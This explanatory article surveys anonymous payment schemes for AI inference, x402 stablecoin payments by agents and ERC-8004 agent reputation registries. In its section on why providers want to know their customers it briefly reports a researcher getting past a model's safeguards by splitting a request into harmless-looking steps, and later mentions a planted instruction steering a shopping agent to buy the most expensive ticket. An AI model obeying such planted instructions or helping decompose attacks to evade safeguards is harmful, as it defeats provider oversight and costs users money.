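In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin suggested that a language model agreed on in advance could judge abuse and a smart contract could enforce its decisions. He tried something similar in July. The Block's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin 'vibe-codes' anonymous billboard demo with onchain moderation* (2026) describes the demo, a message board where people put down a deposit and post anonymously. A local model reads a policy on the ledger and flags posts that break it.

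A message board is an easier case because anyone can read the post and question the verdict. With a private request, someone has to show the text to the model and prove that the model gave the verdict. Buterin's open-model dilemma also applies, because users could practise on a copy of an open judge model.

She could appeal without giving her name by proving in zero knowledge that she knows the secret behind the nullifier, then sending her request to an arbitrator. But the arbitrator would have to read the request, which might identify her if it's about her own health or job.

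### Deposits, addresses and timing

The deposit is public. If the user bought her coins on an exchange that checked her passport, the exchange can connect her to the address that paid into the contract. Another forum participant pointed out that if she deposits $100 and a new anonymous user appears minutes later, observers can guess that the two are the same person, especially if few people are using the scheme. Waiting before using the credits would help, as would a deposit method that hides the sender and the amount.

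The provider also sees the internet address each request comes from. Tor hides this address by passing the request through several relays, but it forwards traffic almost immediately, so someone who can watch both the user's connection and the provider's may be able to match a message going in with one coming out a moment later.

A mixnet makes such matching harder. Its relays accept only packets of one size and hold each for a random time, so packets leave in a different order than they arrived. Users' devices also send decoy packets, which hide when a user is making a real request. *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025) explains that mixnets can protect against someone who watches every link in the network, which Tor can't do. But the paper also uses a language model trained to analyse mixnet traffic, and shows that some settings protect users less than others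 with the same average delay.

*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) describes a mixnet for AI requests. The user leaves an encrypted question in storage, and a computing service collects it and leaves the answer somewhere else for her to fetch. The service can still read the question. The system groups running times into standard lengths, because the time a model takes can reveal the kind of question. Liao considers the delay acceptable based on calculations, but hasn't measured it on a running network.

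Timing can reveal a lot about a chat even when nobody can read the text. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested 28 models and found that an eavesdropper could often use the size and timing of encrypted packets to tell whether a chat was about a chosen topic. The provider has more information than an eavesdropper. The former Hugging Face engineer argued that the length of each answer, how long it took to start and how quickly it arrived could link a user's requests even if the payments couldn't.

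### Recognising people by what they write

Some questions are sensitive only if the provider knows who is asking. Ken Liu, a Stanford PhD student, gives the example of where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, a question many people might ask. But a user who uploads her CV and then talks for an hour about her marriage has identified herself, even if she paid anonymously.

Much less than a CV may be enough to identify someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, based on their posts but with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and usually gave up on the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4.

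These users had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Another test used interviews that scientists had given to an AI, which are closer to ordinary chats. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, though the researchers couldn't fully verify the matches.

The agent worked from facts such as jobs and interests, but writing style can also identify people. Stylometry compares texts by word choice and structure. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) says this took custom code in 2023, but now a user can ask a model to guess who wrote a passage. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognise her from short snippets of her writing.

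In June 2026 Buterin challenged people to use AI to find an Ethereum document he had written anonymously. According to crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin challenges AI to unmask his anonymous Ethereum work*, he called it a document of medium importance and estimated that 200 to 2,000 others mattered at least as much. When the article appeared, nobody had publicly confirmed a success. Buterin is an unusually easy target because he has published so much under his own name, while a request to translate one sentence would give a model very little text to compare.

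Buterin concedes that ZK-API needs to be combined with mixnets and a local model that removes private details from requests. He argues that it would still be worth having, because even if a provider linked 80% of a user's requests by content and timing, the other 20% would stay anonymous. With an ordinary account, the provider links every request. But the user can't know which requests will stay anonymous, so she shouldn't write as if all of them will.

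### Blind signatures, without a ledger

Blind signatures are a simpler way to sell anonymous credits. Privacy Guides' *Privacy Pass* (2025) compares a blind signature to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The user puts a slip of paper with a random serial number inside, and the provider takes her payment and signs the outside. The carbon copies the signature onto the slip, which she removes and spends later. The provider recognises its signature but didn't see the number when it signed, so it can't tell which customer bought the credit.

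As an example with numbers far too small to be secure, suppose a signature is valid if dividing its cube by 33 leaves the serial number as the remainder. Only the provider knows that it can make such signatures by raising a number to the seventh power.

- The user picks the serial number 5 and a secret number, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7.
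- The provider calculates 7⁷ = 823,543 and returns the remainder, 28.
- She divides 28 by her secret number and gets 14. This is a valid signature, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The provider saw 7 and 28, and later sees 5 and 14. With realistic numbers, it can't connect the two pairs.

Chainbound's *Private API Credits* applies this method to API payments using Privacy Pass, an existing system. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) describes a version in which the user can restrict a credit to one website or a limited period without telling the issuer. The restriction makes a stolen credit less useful.

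Blind signatures expose the same information as ZK-API, including the user's address, timing and text. They don't need a penalty for double spending if one provider issues and accepts the credits, because it can reject a serial number it has seen before. A penalty becomes useful when several providers accept the same credits and can't compare their records in time. A provider could also handle variable prices by selling one-cent credits and signing new ones as change.

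A ledger's main advantage is that it can protect the buyer's money. Someone who buys $10 of blind-signed credits has to trust the company to honour them, as with a gift card, whereas a smart contract could hold the deposit until the provider earns it. A ledger also lets people pay without a bank and makes it public when a provider destroys a stake. It doesn't make the requests more private, and the public deposit makes the purchase less private. For small sums with a single provider, blind signatures seem better.

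### Why providers want to know their customers

Accounts help providers limit free use. *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes attackers who create thousands of accounts from changing home internet addresses to use up free allowances. Prepaid credits largely solve this problem because users have already paid for every request.

Detecting misuse is harder because someone planning an attack can split it into steps that each look harmless, and a provider that can't link requests can't tell that the steps belong together. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the same scientists' interviews in which a researcher got past a model's safeguards this way. ZK-API's policy stake doesn't help, because the provider can punish a user only for a request that breaks the rules by itself. Unlinkable requests protect attackers as much as dissidents, and no proof can show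 which of the two a user is.

Providers also have legal duties. American companies generally can't sell services to people under US sanctions, and one forum participant argued that OpenAI couldn't adopt ZK-API because of rules on identifying customers and preventing money laundering. But a company can check someone's identity when it sells the credits and still not know how she spends them, which weakens this objection. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) similarly separates the two steps for online age checks, and can still bill for each check. Checking buyers doesn't, however, reveal who is misusing the model later.

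### What people can use

Nobody in the forum discussion reported a full ZK-API service open to customers. Developers at Zeko, a ledger project, built a demonstration of most of the proposal but left out the anonymous limit on use and the penalty, which would have slowed the proofs. Another participant was building a prototype. By October, Buterin's own assistant could pay for remote calls anonymously.

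OpenAnonymity, which Buterin mentions as a similar project, has a working chat service. Its creators, Liu and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan, described it in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. Users spend tickets to send requests to commercial models without an account. Augmented Mind's *Ken Liu* lists blind signatures among the project's techniques. A university was paying for the service, and Liu said they might have to start charging if the money ran out. He and Chi were also discussing next steps with the Ethereum Foundation.

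Larger services mostly rely on an intermediary. DuckDuckGo, for example, offers chats with OpenAI and Anthropic models, but notes that Anthropic may keep chats to comply with the law or combat malicious use.

OpenGradient, another intermediary, tries to limit misuse without reading its users' requests. According to its *Privacy by design*, a relay has access to the user's address but not her request, and a TEE then passes the request to the model provider without her identity. According to its *Terms of Use*, a program inside the TEE screens each prompt and normally records only whether the prompt broke a rule and, if so, the kind of violation. The company suspends accounts that repeatedly break the rules. It can do this because it keeps each customer's email address and billing details, which ZK-API would not require.

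## x402: stablecoin payments by AI agents, compared with cards and accounts

Customers of services like OpenGradient pay through an account. x402 is a payment standard that lets a program pay for a single web request without one. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced it in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply like "404 Not Found" in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the reply dates from 1997, but its designers reserved it for future use because the web had no practical way to collect very small payments.

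Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) reports that x402, which Coinbase used to run alone, moved to the Linux Foundation in April 2026, under a body with more than twenty members. The members include Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Circle, the company that issues USDC.

### From request to delivery

Suppose the train agent wants to know whether a connection in Lyon is likely to run late, and a data company sells such forecasts for 1 cent each. In the usual arrangement, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe, the purchase goes through six steps:

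1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives the price, the coin, the ledger and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent's worth of USDC to that address. It is valid only for a short time (106 seconds in one example) and contains a random number, so the ledger will accept it only once. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
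4. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that deals with the ledger for many sellers. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount, the recipient and the buyer's balance.
5. The server prepares the forecast. The facilitator then submits the authorisation to the ledger and pays the ledger's fee, known as gas. The coins move from the buyer to the seller.
6. The server sends the forecast.

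The signature fixes the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator never has to hold the buyer's money. Nearly all x402 payments use Solana or Base, a ledger that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

Sellers can also charge by usage. The buyer signs a maximum amount, and the seller collects what the request cost. In a third version, the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers in one transaction. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that none of these versions releases the buyer's money if the seller fails to deliver.

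Paying through x402 doesn't hide the buyer's identity the way ZK-API would. If an agent keeps using one wallet, anyone can see on the ledger which sellers it has paid.

### Payments that sellers never collect

When a shop checks a credit card, the bank sets the money aside for the shop. In x402, the facilitator can confirm in milliseconds that a buyer has enough money, but it doesn't reserve that money, so the buyer may spend it before the payment goes through.

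*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) describes several ways in which buyers could exploit this gap and other weaknesses. The signature didn't identify the item, so a payment for one item could unlock another at the same price. Sellers sometimes accepted one payment for two requests that arrived together. Some sellers of AI answers delivered the text as the model wrote it and then couldn't collect the money, and in the worst tests they received none of it.

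The researchers attacked only their own accounts, using less than a dollar of real money. They also surveyed public listings and found many services with the same weaknesses, but the survey doesn't show that anyone had exploited them.

The researchers proposed including the item's name in the signature, locking each payment while a request is using it, and holding back the answer until the money has arrived. They also tested defences that the seller and facilitator can adopt without changing the standard. None of 500 attacks succeeded against these defences, which added 28 milliseconds to a typical request. Coinbase had known about the flaws since November 2025. By publication, x402's developers had adopted a partial fix on Solana, where the software now keeps a record of each payment for two minutes to reject duplicates.

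Hidden "thinking" tokens create a pricing problem that software can't fix. Many models write these tokens before they answer, and they cost the seller money although the buyer never sees them. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller from 1 to 9 cents, and the seller prices it by its visible length. At a price of 1 cent, a buyer who provokes long thinking can cost the seller nine times what he pays. At 9 cents, an honest buyer may pay nine times what the answer cost. At 3 cents, the price can be too low or too high by a factor of three, and Ling and colleagues prove that no price can keep both errors smaller than that. The seller could charge for the hidden tokens as well, but the buyer would then have to trust the seller's count.

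Facilitators also had faults. Wang and colleagues tested 15 that together handled 99% of x402 transactions, and each broke at least one of eight basic security rules. Some faults let buyers avoid paying, some let attackers take money, and others made buyers pay without getting anything in return. The operators acknowledged the problems, and some, including Coinbase, made changes. Because so many sellers share a few facilitators, a single fault or repair can affect thousands of sellers.

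### Where the money went on Base

Supporters often cite the number of x402 payments as evidence that AI agents have begun to form an economy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this claim for Base in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, covering the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators, and found 136,708,672 payments worth $44,121,384.

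To find fake trading on ledgers, investigators usually look for signs of automation, such as identical amounts, regular timing, and many wallets funded from one source. These signs don't work for x402 because honest buyers may show all of them. An AI agent is automated by definition. A data service may charge everyone exactly a tenth of a cent, and a company that runs agents for thousands of customers may fund all their wallets from one account.

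The researchers therefore checked whether money reached anyone outside the buyer's group. For example, someone might put $50 into each of ten wallets, which together make 50,000 one-cent payments to a shop. If the shop sends the $500 back to the person who funded the wallets, nobody has bought anything. If the $500 goes to an outsider, some or all of it may have paid for a real service.

To apply this test, they traced the x402 payments, the money that had funded the paying wallets, and the money that later left the recipients. They treated wallets as a group if the wallets shared an unusual funder or had improbably similar addresses. Exchanges didn't count as a shared funder because they send money to many unrelated customers.

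| Type of payment | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.20% | 54.08% ($23.9 million) |
| Internal | Buyer and seller belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% ($7.4 million) |
| Unattributed | No link found between buyer and seller | 15.02% | 29.09% ($12.8 million) |

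Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group had 337 paying wallets, each of which had received $40 or $50 from the group's funder. These wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. This cost the group about $6,900.

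Some "internal" payments may be real purchases, since a company that runs agents for customers could pass their purchases through its own wallets. The researchers make no claims about anyone's intentions. Some of the grouping could also be wrong. If the groups backed by only one kind of evidence turned out to be independent buyers and sellers, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%.

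### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Ling and colleagues can only say that between $187,861 and $20,258,746 of the $44.1 million bought services from independent sellers. The lower figure includes only unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. The upper figure includes every payment they couldn't prove was fictitious.

Most of the gap is the roughly $12.6 million sent to addresses outside the catalogue. Nobody can identify the owners, which could be private data services or people moving their own money. The other $7.4 million is the internal payments, some of which may come from real customers' purchases that don't appear on the ledger. The ledger doesn't show whether anyone delivered a forecast or an answer, so sellers' records could narrow the range.

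Even the lower figure, $187,861, may include some trade that isn't independent, because a buyer and a seller may be related even if no link between them was found.

The researchers also trained a program on examples labelled by seven people, then used it to classify the 457,400 unattributed buyers by their behaviour. It classed 88% as resembling fake buyers. But the labellers faced the same problem that honest agents and fake buyers look alike, so the researchers were right to leave this result out of their range.

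The timing of payments also suggests that much of the real demand came from people who had asked a program to do something. Wallets that paid services in the catalogue were much more active at some hours than at others, as if people were using them during the day, while fictitious and internal payments continued at an almost even rate around the clock. However, an agent that made real payments through the night would also look fake by this test.

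Inflating the payment count was cheap because facilitators usually paid the gas, which would have cost about $356,000 for all 137 million payments. There was reason to inflate it because public rankings list services by number of payments, and promoters of some coins cited the totals. The count had its largest lasting fall when Coinbase's facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026. Several of the big groups were winding down at about the same time, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

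The catalogue was also inflated. Its 25,163 listings on Base used only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Two publishers had produced 77% of the listings and together earned about $2,234.

### The industry's own counts

Companies have published several other totals. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, repeats a count by Keyrock, a cryptocurrency trading firm. TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which sell tools for tracing money on ledgers, have also counted payments, TRM Labs in *Who's actually paying* and Chainalysis in a report that FintecDaily summarises.

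| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock | Payments by agents, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | Over $73 million |
| TRM Labs | x402 on three ledgers, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis | x402 on all ledgers, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

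Keyrock's total is about $20 million higher than TRM Labs', although it covers a shorter period. TRM Labs counted only payments that went through known x402 facilitators, which may explain some of the difference. Keyrock profits if people trade more cryptocurrency. TRM Labs treats its total as a starting point and asks how much of the activity is real commerce and how much comes from agents rather than ordinary automation.

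Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* introduces research on agent payments that Visa commissioned and then published with the data company Artemis. Visa earns most of its money from cards but says it also wants to support machine payments in stablecoins, so it isn't obvious which findings would benefit it.

Bitquery, a company that sells ledger data, counted 18.3 million x402-style payments on five ledgers in August 2026, worth $2.6 billion. Almost 90% of that value passed through a single bridge, a program that moves coins between ledgers. Users that Bitquery classifies as agents on Base and Polygon made 70% of the payments but moved only about $57,000 in total, less than half a cent per payment.

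According to Chainalysis, the largest group of purchases was inference, followed by data and searches. About 87% of payments were between $0.0001 and $0.10. But TFTC, a site that promotes Bitcoin, cites another Chainalysis finding that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value on Base. The large payment counts therefore come from tiny payments, but most of the money moves in amounts that a card could also handle.

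### A thousand one-cent calls

OpenZeppelin puts the lowest fee for a card payment at about 30 cents. If the train agent paid by card for each 1-cent forecast, 1,000 forecasts would cost $10 plus $300 in fees. But a buyer who expects to need 1,000 forecasts can put $10 into an account with the seller and pay the 30-cent fee once, which adds 3% to the price.

Many American card processors also charge about 2.9% of the amount, so a more realistic fee for the top-up is 59 cents.

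The ledger fee for x402 follows from the gas estimate above. Dividing $355,583 by 136.7 million payments gives about 0.26 cents each.

| How the buyer pays for 1,000 forecasts | Transactions | Total fees | Fees as a share of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, one payment per forecast | 1,000 | $300 | 3,000% |
| x402, one payment per forecast | 1,000 | $2.60 | 26% |
| Card, one top-up at 30 cents plus 2.9% | 1 | $0.59 | 5.9% |
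| Card, one top-up at 30 cents | 1 | $0.30 | 3% |
| x402, one deposit and 1,000 vouchers | 2 | About $0.005 | 0.05% |

The x402 figures are rough because gas prices change. The academic estimate ranges from $0.70 to $4.05 for 1,000 separate payments, and the fees Wang and colleagues recorded come to about $1.70. The last row assumes that making the deposit and redeeming the vouchers each cost as much as an ordinary payment. The buyer may not notice any of these costs, since the facilitator pays the gas. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells access to ledgers, reports that Coinbase's facilitator handles 1,000 transactions a month free, enough to cover this example. A seller with more transactions than that would have to pay for the additional ones.

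Paying through x402 costs much less than making a thousand card payments but more than topping up a prepaid account once, unless the buyer makes a deposit on the ledger too. Most of the saving comes from combining payments, which prepaid accounts already do. Separate x402 payments, at 0.26 cents each, cost less than a 30-cent top-up only for the first 115 forecasts.

The comparison changes when the agent buys small amounts from many sellers, which x402 handles well. If the agent needed one forecast from each of 1,000 companies, a $10 top-up with each would tie up $10,000 to buy $10 worth of data. An intermediary could also avoid this by taking one deposit and paying all the sellers, as OpenRouter does for models, but it would see every purchase and could turn the buyer away.

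### What accounts and cards offer in return

Opening an account interrupts an agent that finds a useful service halfway through a task. Webeconomia lists five steps for buying from a paid API: open an account, pass an identity check, buy credit, keep a secret key safe, and pay. With x402, the agent receives a price, pays it and gets access. Someone must first put USDC into the agent's wallet, which usually requires an account with an exchange that checks identity, but a person who buys from twenty services then needs only that account instead of twenty.

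A shared ledger also works the same way in every country. A seller in Nairobi can accept a one-cent payment from a buyer in Lyon without sharing a bank with the buyer or signing a contract with a card processor. Cards also work across borders, but small sellers in some countries struggle to get approved to accept them. The seller in Nairobi still has to change USDC into shillings to pay rent, and a local exchange will charge a fee.

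TFTC, which prefers Bitcoin, objects that these payments require trust in Circle, which issues USDC, and Coinbase, which controls Base. The objection is reasonable, because Circle can freeze the USDC at any address and Coinbase's facilitator handled 64% of the payments in the academic study. The standard is open, so users can switch to another facilitator or ledger, which is easier than persuading a card network to change its rules, but for now most x402 payments still go through a company.

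Businesses that buy a lot of data often prefer a monthly bill. They can check it before they pay and refuse to pay for forecasts that never arrived. The seller has to know who they are and trust them to pay, so monthly billing doesn't suit a stranger's agent buying a single answer.

Consumer protection matters more as amounts rise. If a 1-cent forecast never arrives, the buyer loses a cent and can stop using that seller. If she pays $40 over x402 for a train ticket that never arrives, the ledger cannot reverse the payment. With a card, she could ask her bank for a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the seller. Sellers pay for this protection through fees and occasional false claims, and usually pass the cost on to buyers. The protection is worth that cost for a train ticket but not for a forecast. Escrow could offer something similar on a ledger, at extra cost.

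### Other ways for agents to pay

In June 2026, a group of lawyers and payment specialists counted four major standards that had appeared within about a year, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). The standards do different jobs, and a single purchase may use more than one.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user has allowed. She can sign a mandate for a particular basket at a set price, or one that sets conditions, such as "a ticket to Lyon on Friday for under $50". AP2 doesn't move the money, so the agent may pay by card, by bank transfer or over x402.

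*Signed but Unbound* (2026) describes an "authority gap" in combining AP2 with x402. The AP2 mandate may specify a Friday ticket, but the x402 authorisation contains only wallet addresses, an amount, a time limit and a random number, so the ledger will move the coins even if the agent buys a Saturday ticket. The wallet, or some other program outside the model, has to compare the purchase with the mandate before signing.

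The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets users shop inside a chat. The user confirms the purchase, and Stripe gives the seller a payment credential limited to that seller and amount. The seller charges it like a card and remains responsible for delivery and returns.

Stripe also developed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with Tempo, a ledger built for payments. Like x402, MPP serves programs that buy data or inference. According to Dune, a data company that sells its own services through MPP, an agent can approve a spending limit and then make many small payments without a ledger transaction for each. MPP also accepts cards, through a specification from Visa. The figures in Dune's *Agentic payments* cover only the MPP payments that settle on the ledger.

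Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, which let a cardholder approve an agent and help shops tell it apart from unwanted bots. Payments go through the existing card networks.

| System | Who authorises a payment | Who can reverse it | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | The agent's wallet, within any limits its owner has set | Only the seller, by sending a refund | The buyer if nothing arrives, or the seller if it delivers first and can't collect |
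| AP2 | The user, through a signed mandate | Depends on the payment method | Depends on the payment method, with the mandate as evidence |
| ACP | The user, by confirming the purchase in the chat | The seller, or the bank through a chargeback | The seller or the bank, under card rules |
| MPP | The agent, within a limit approved in advance | For coins, only the seller; for cards, also the bank | As with x402 for coins, and under card rules for cards |
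| Visa and Mastercard schemes | The cardholder, who approves the agent and its limits | The seller, or the bank through a chargeback | The seller or the bank, or the cardholder if the purchase counts as authorised |

Whether a user can get money back therefore depends more on the payment method than on the agent standard. A mandate or chat confirmation helps prove what the user wanted, but someone still needs the power to return the money.

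### The law in late 2026

Governments have done more to regulate stablecoins than to regulate the agents that spend them. The US GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to hold safe assets worth at least as much as their coins in circulation. The European Union already has similar rules, and since July 2026 companies that offer cryptocurrency services there have needed a licence. These laws make USDC more likely to stay worth a dollar, but they don't get a buyer's money back when a seller fails to deliver.

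US law limits a cardholder's losses from unauthorized charges. The limit is $50 for credit cards, and for debit cards it depends on how quickly the cardholder reports the problem. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed extending the debit-card rules to some stablecoin wallets, but it withdrew the proposal four months later.

Card rules are harder to apply when an agent makes the purchase. If a cardholder gives an agent her card and an instruction planted by someone else makes it buy the most expensive ticket, her bank could argue that she authorised the purchase, whereas she plainly didn't authorise one made by a thief who stole her card number. European rules also generally require a customer to confirm an online payment in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Small payments can be exempt, but only up to a limit, so an agent that shops while its owner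 is asleep may need her approval in advance.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, assumes that a person or an institution remains legally responsible for what an agent does. This is consistent with a US law from 2000, under which software can form a binding contract if its action is legally attributable to the person being bound. Gong wants systems to record who authorised each action, what limits applied and whether the seller delivered. An x402 payment records that a wallet approved the transfer, but not whether the wallet's owner had allowed that purchase or received what she paid for. If her agent buys the wrong ticket through x402, she may have a good legal claim against the seller or the agent's maker, but she will have to find them and collect the money herself.

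## ERC-8004: public registries of agent identity and reputation

Before the train agent pays a stranger's agent a cent for a delay forecast, it has to decide whether the stranger is likely to deliver. Banks and card networks check a seller's identity before letting it take payments. On a ledger, as Gong points out, a program with a wallet can trade without anyone opening an account for it. A useless forecast costs only a cent, but the train agent might next want to hire a stranger's agent to buy a $40 ticket.

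ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for public registries in which agents can look each other up. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft in August 2025. Agents could already describe their skills and pass tasks to one another through Google's A2A protocol, but the three objected that A2A assumes the agents trust each other.

The registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum's official account promised they would let AI services work together "without gatekeepers", although the standard was still a draft.

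### What the ledger stores and what it links to

Each ledger that adopts the standard gets its own set of registries. Storing data on a ledger is expensive, so longer documents stay elsewhere.

| Registry | On the ledger | Behind a link |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and its payment wallet | A registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses |
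| Reputation | A score, up to two labels and the reviewer's address | An optional file with comments, the task and proof of payment |
| Validation | Who checked a piece of work, and a result from 0 to 100 | The work itself and evidence for the result |

The ledger also logs a hash of the review file, so readers can tell if someone has altered it, though they can't recover a deleted file. A registration file stored at an ordinary web address has less protection, because its owner can rewrite it without changing anything on the ledger. A pre-launch revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* also warns that the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

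Reviews stay with the identity, which its owner can sell like other items on the ledger, so a dishonest buyer would inherit the previous owner's good reviews. In the standard's forum thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an identity doesn't specify which language model the agent uses. An owner could therefore earn good reviews with a strong model and then switch to a cheaper one.

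### From registration to a first review

Suppose a company wants to sell delay forecasts. The first three steps below follow *ERC-8004 contracts*, the documentation for the standard's official code, as does the method for combining reviews in the last step.

1. The company registers an agent and receives a number for it.
2. It publishes a registration file with the price and the service's address, and puts the link on the ledger.
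3. If it wants payments to go to a separate wallet, it proves that it controls that wallet.
4. The train agent finds the listing, sees that there are no reviews yet, and risks a cent on a forecast.
5. After the train arrives, it posts a score of 90, with a link to a file that identifies the payment.
6. The next buyer's program chooses which reviewers and labels to count, and asks the contract for the average.

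The contract rejects reviews from the agent's owner and anyone authorised to manage the agent. It accepts them from any other wallet, so step 5 does not require step 4.

Agent 14645 received reviews the day after the launch. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page on a site for browsing these records, shows a score of 80 and a comment that the way "they've standardized agent interactions" will change the industry. Quicknode also lists a review from 34 minutes later that gives a score of 84 and praises the agent for giving reasons as well as a score. The ledger numbers each reviewer's reviews of an agent separately, and both of these are number 1, so they came from different wallets. Neither review identifies a job the agent did.

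### What the registries contained by May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a ledger associated with the exchange Binance, from launch to 13 May. The three ledgers had 173,473 registered agents in total. The researchers also looked for Sybil identities, which are false identities that one party runs to look like many parties.

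| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

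The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). It also calls the services "live", but the analysis counts services declared in the files, so fewer may respond. Even if all of them do, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations led to a service.

Many of the others are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never linked to a file, and almost half had been registered in bulk. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but about 49,000 agents, nearly all of them on BSC, used the same trading-agent template. Some platforms register identities for their users, so bulk registration isn't necessarily dishonest. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses.

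The reviews contain little evidence that anyone used the agents. On each ledger, at least 98.7% of reviews cited neither a payment nor a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had not made any USDC payment of the kind x402 uses, to anyone. Some of those reviewers may have used a free service or paid from another wallet, but it is unlikely that most did.

### How the researchers identified Sybil reviewers

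A new wallet usually needs some of the ledger's own coin to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues found the address that first sent coins to each reviewer, then that address's own first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source, even if the reviewers were on different ledgers.

This method could wrongly link strangers who withdrew coins from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges, which Ling and colleagues did when they looked for fictitious x402 payments. A marketplace that gives new customers a few cents for fees would also make its customers look like one person.

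Some groups may be coordinated without being fraudulent. A company that automatically tests thousands of agents might post results from twenty wallets, and buyers might find those results useful. Many of the labels on Base concern risk, which is what such a company would measure. On Base and BSC, removing the flagged reviews usually raised the averages of agents that had any reviews left, so the flagged reviewers there weren't simply inflating scores. On Ethereum, removing them lowered the average by a median of 11 points, which fits the usual idea of fake reviews much better.

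The method can also miss Sybils. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, the kind of funder the method excludes. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

So I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages of flagged reviewers, especially on Ethereum and Base. The conclusion about BSC is much safer because it doesn't depend on many doubtful links. Twenty reviewers who shared a funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, or 74% of all reviews on that ledger. Twenty unrelated customers would be very unlikely to average more than a thousand reviews each in three months.

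### What a false reputation costs

Posting a review costs only the ledger's fee, which had a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents scored on a 0–100 scale, one more review of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90, so these fees are the median costs of faking a good reputation. The median agent on Base that had received traceable x402 payments had earned 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of the fake review.

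An agent with more reviews costs more to promote, but not much more. If it has 20 reviews averaging 85, ten new scores of 100 bring the average to 90:

(20 × 85 + 10 × 100) ÷ 30 = 90

On Base, those ten reviews would cost 2.7 cents.

### One review on a different scale

The registry has no common scale for feedback. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces the standard's examples, in which a quality rating of 87 out of 100 is stored as 87 and "yes, the service responds" is stored as 1. Reviewers can also enter negative numbers or an agent's revenue in dollars.

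Suppose the forecast agent has four quality ratings of 90, 85, 95 and 90, which average 90. A fifth reviewer enters 1 to confirm that the service responds. If a buyer's program averages all five numbers, the score falls to 72.2, even though the fifth review was favourable. If the fifth reviewer had instead entered the agent's revenue of $1,500, the average would have risen to 372.

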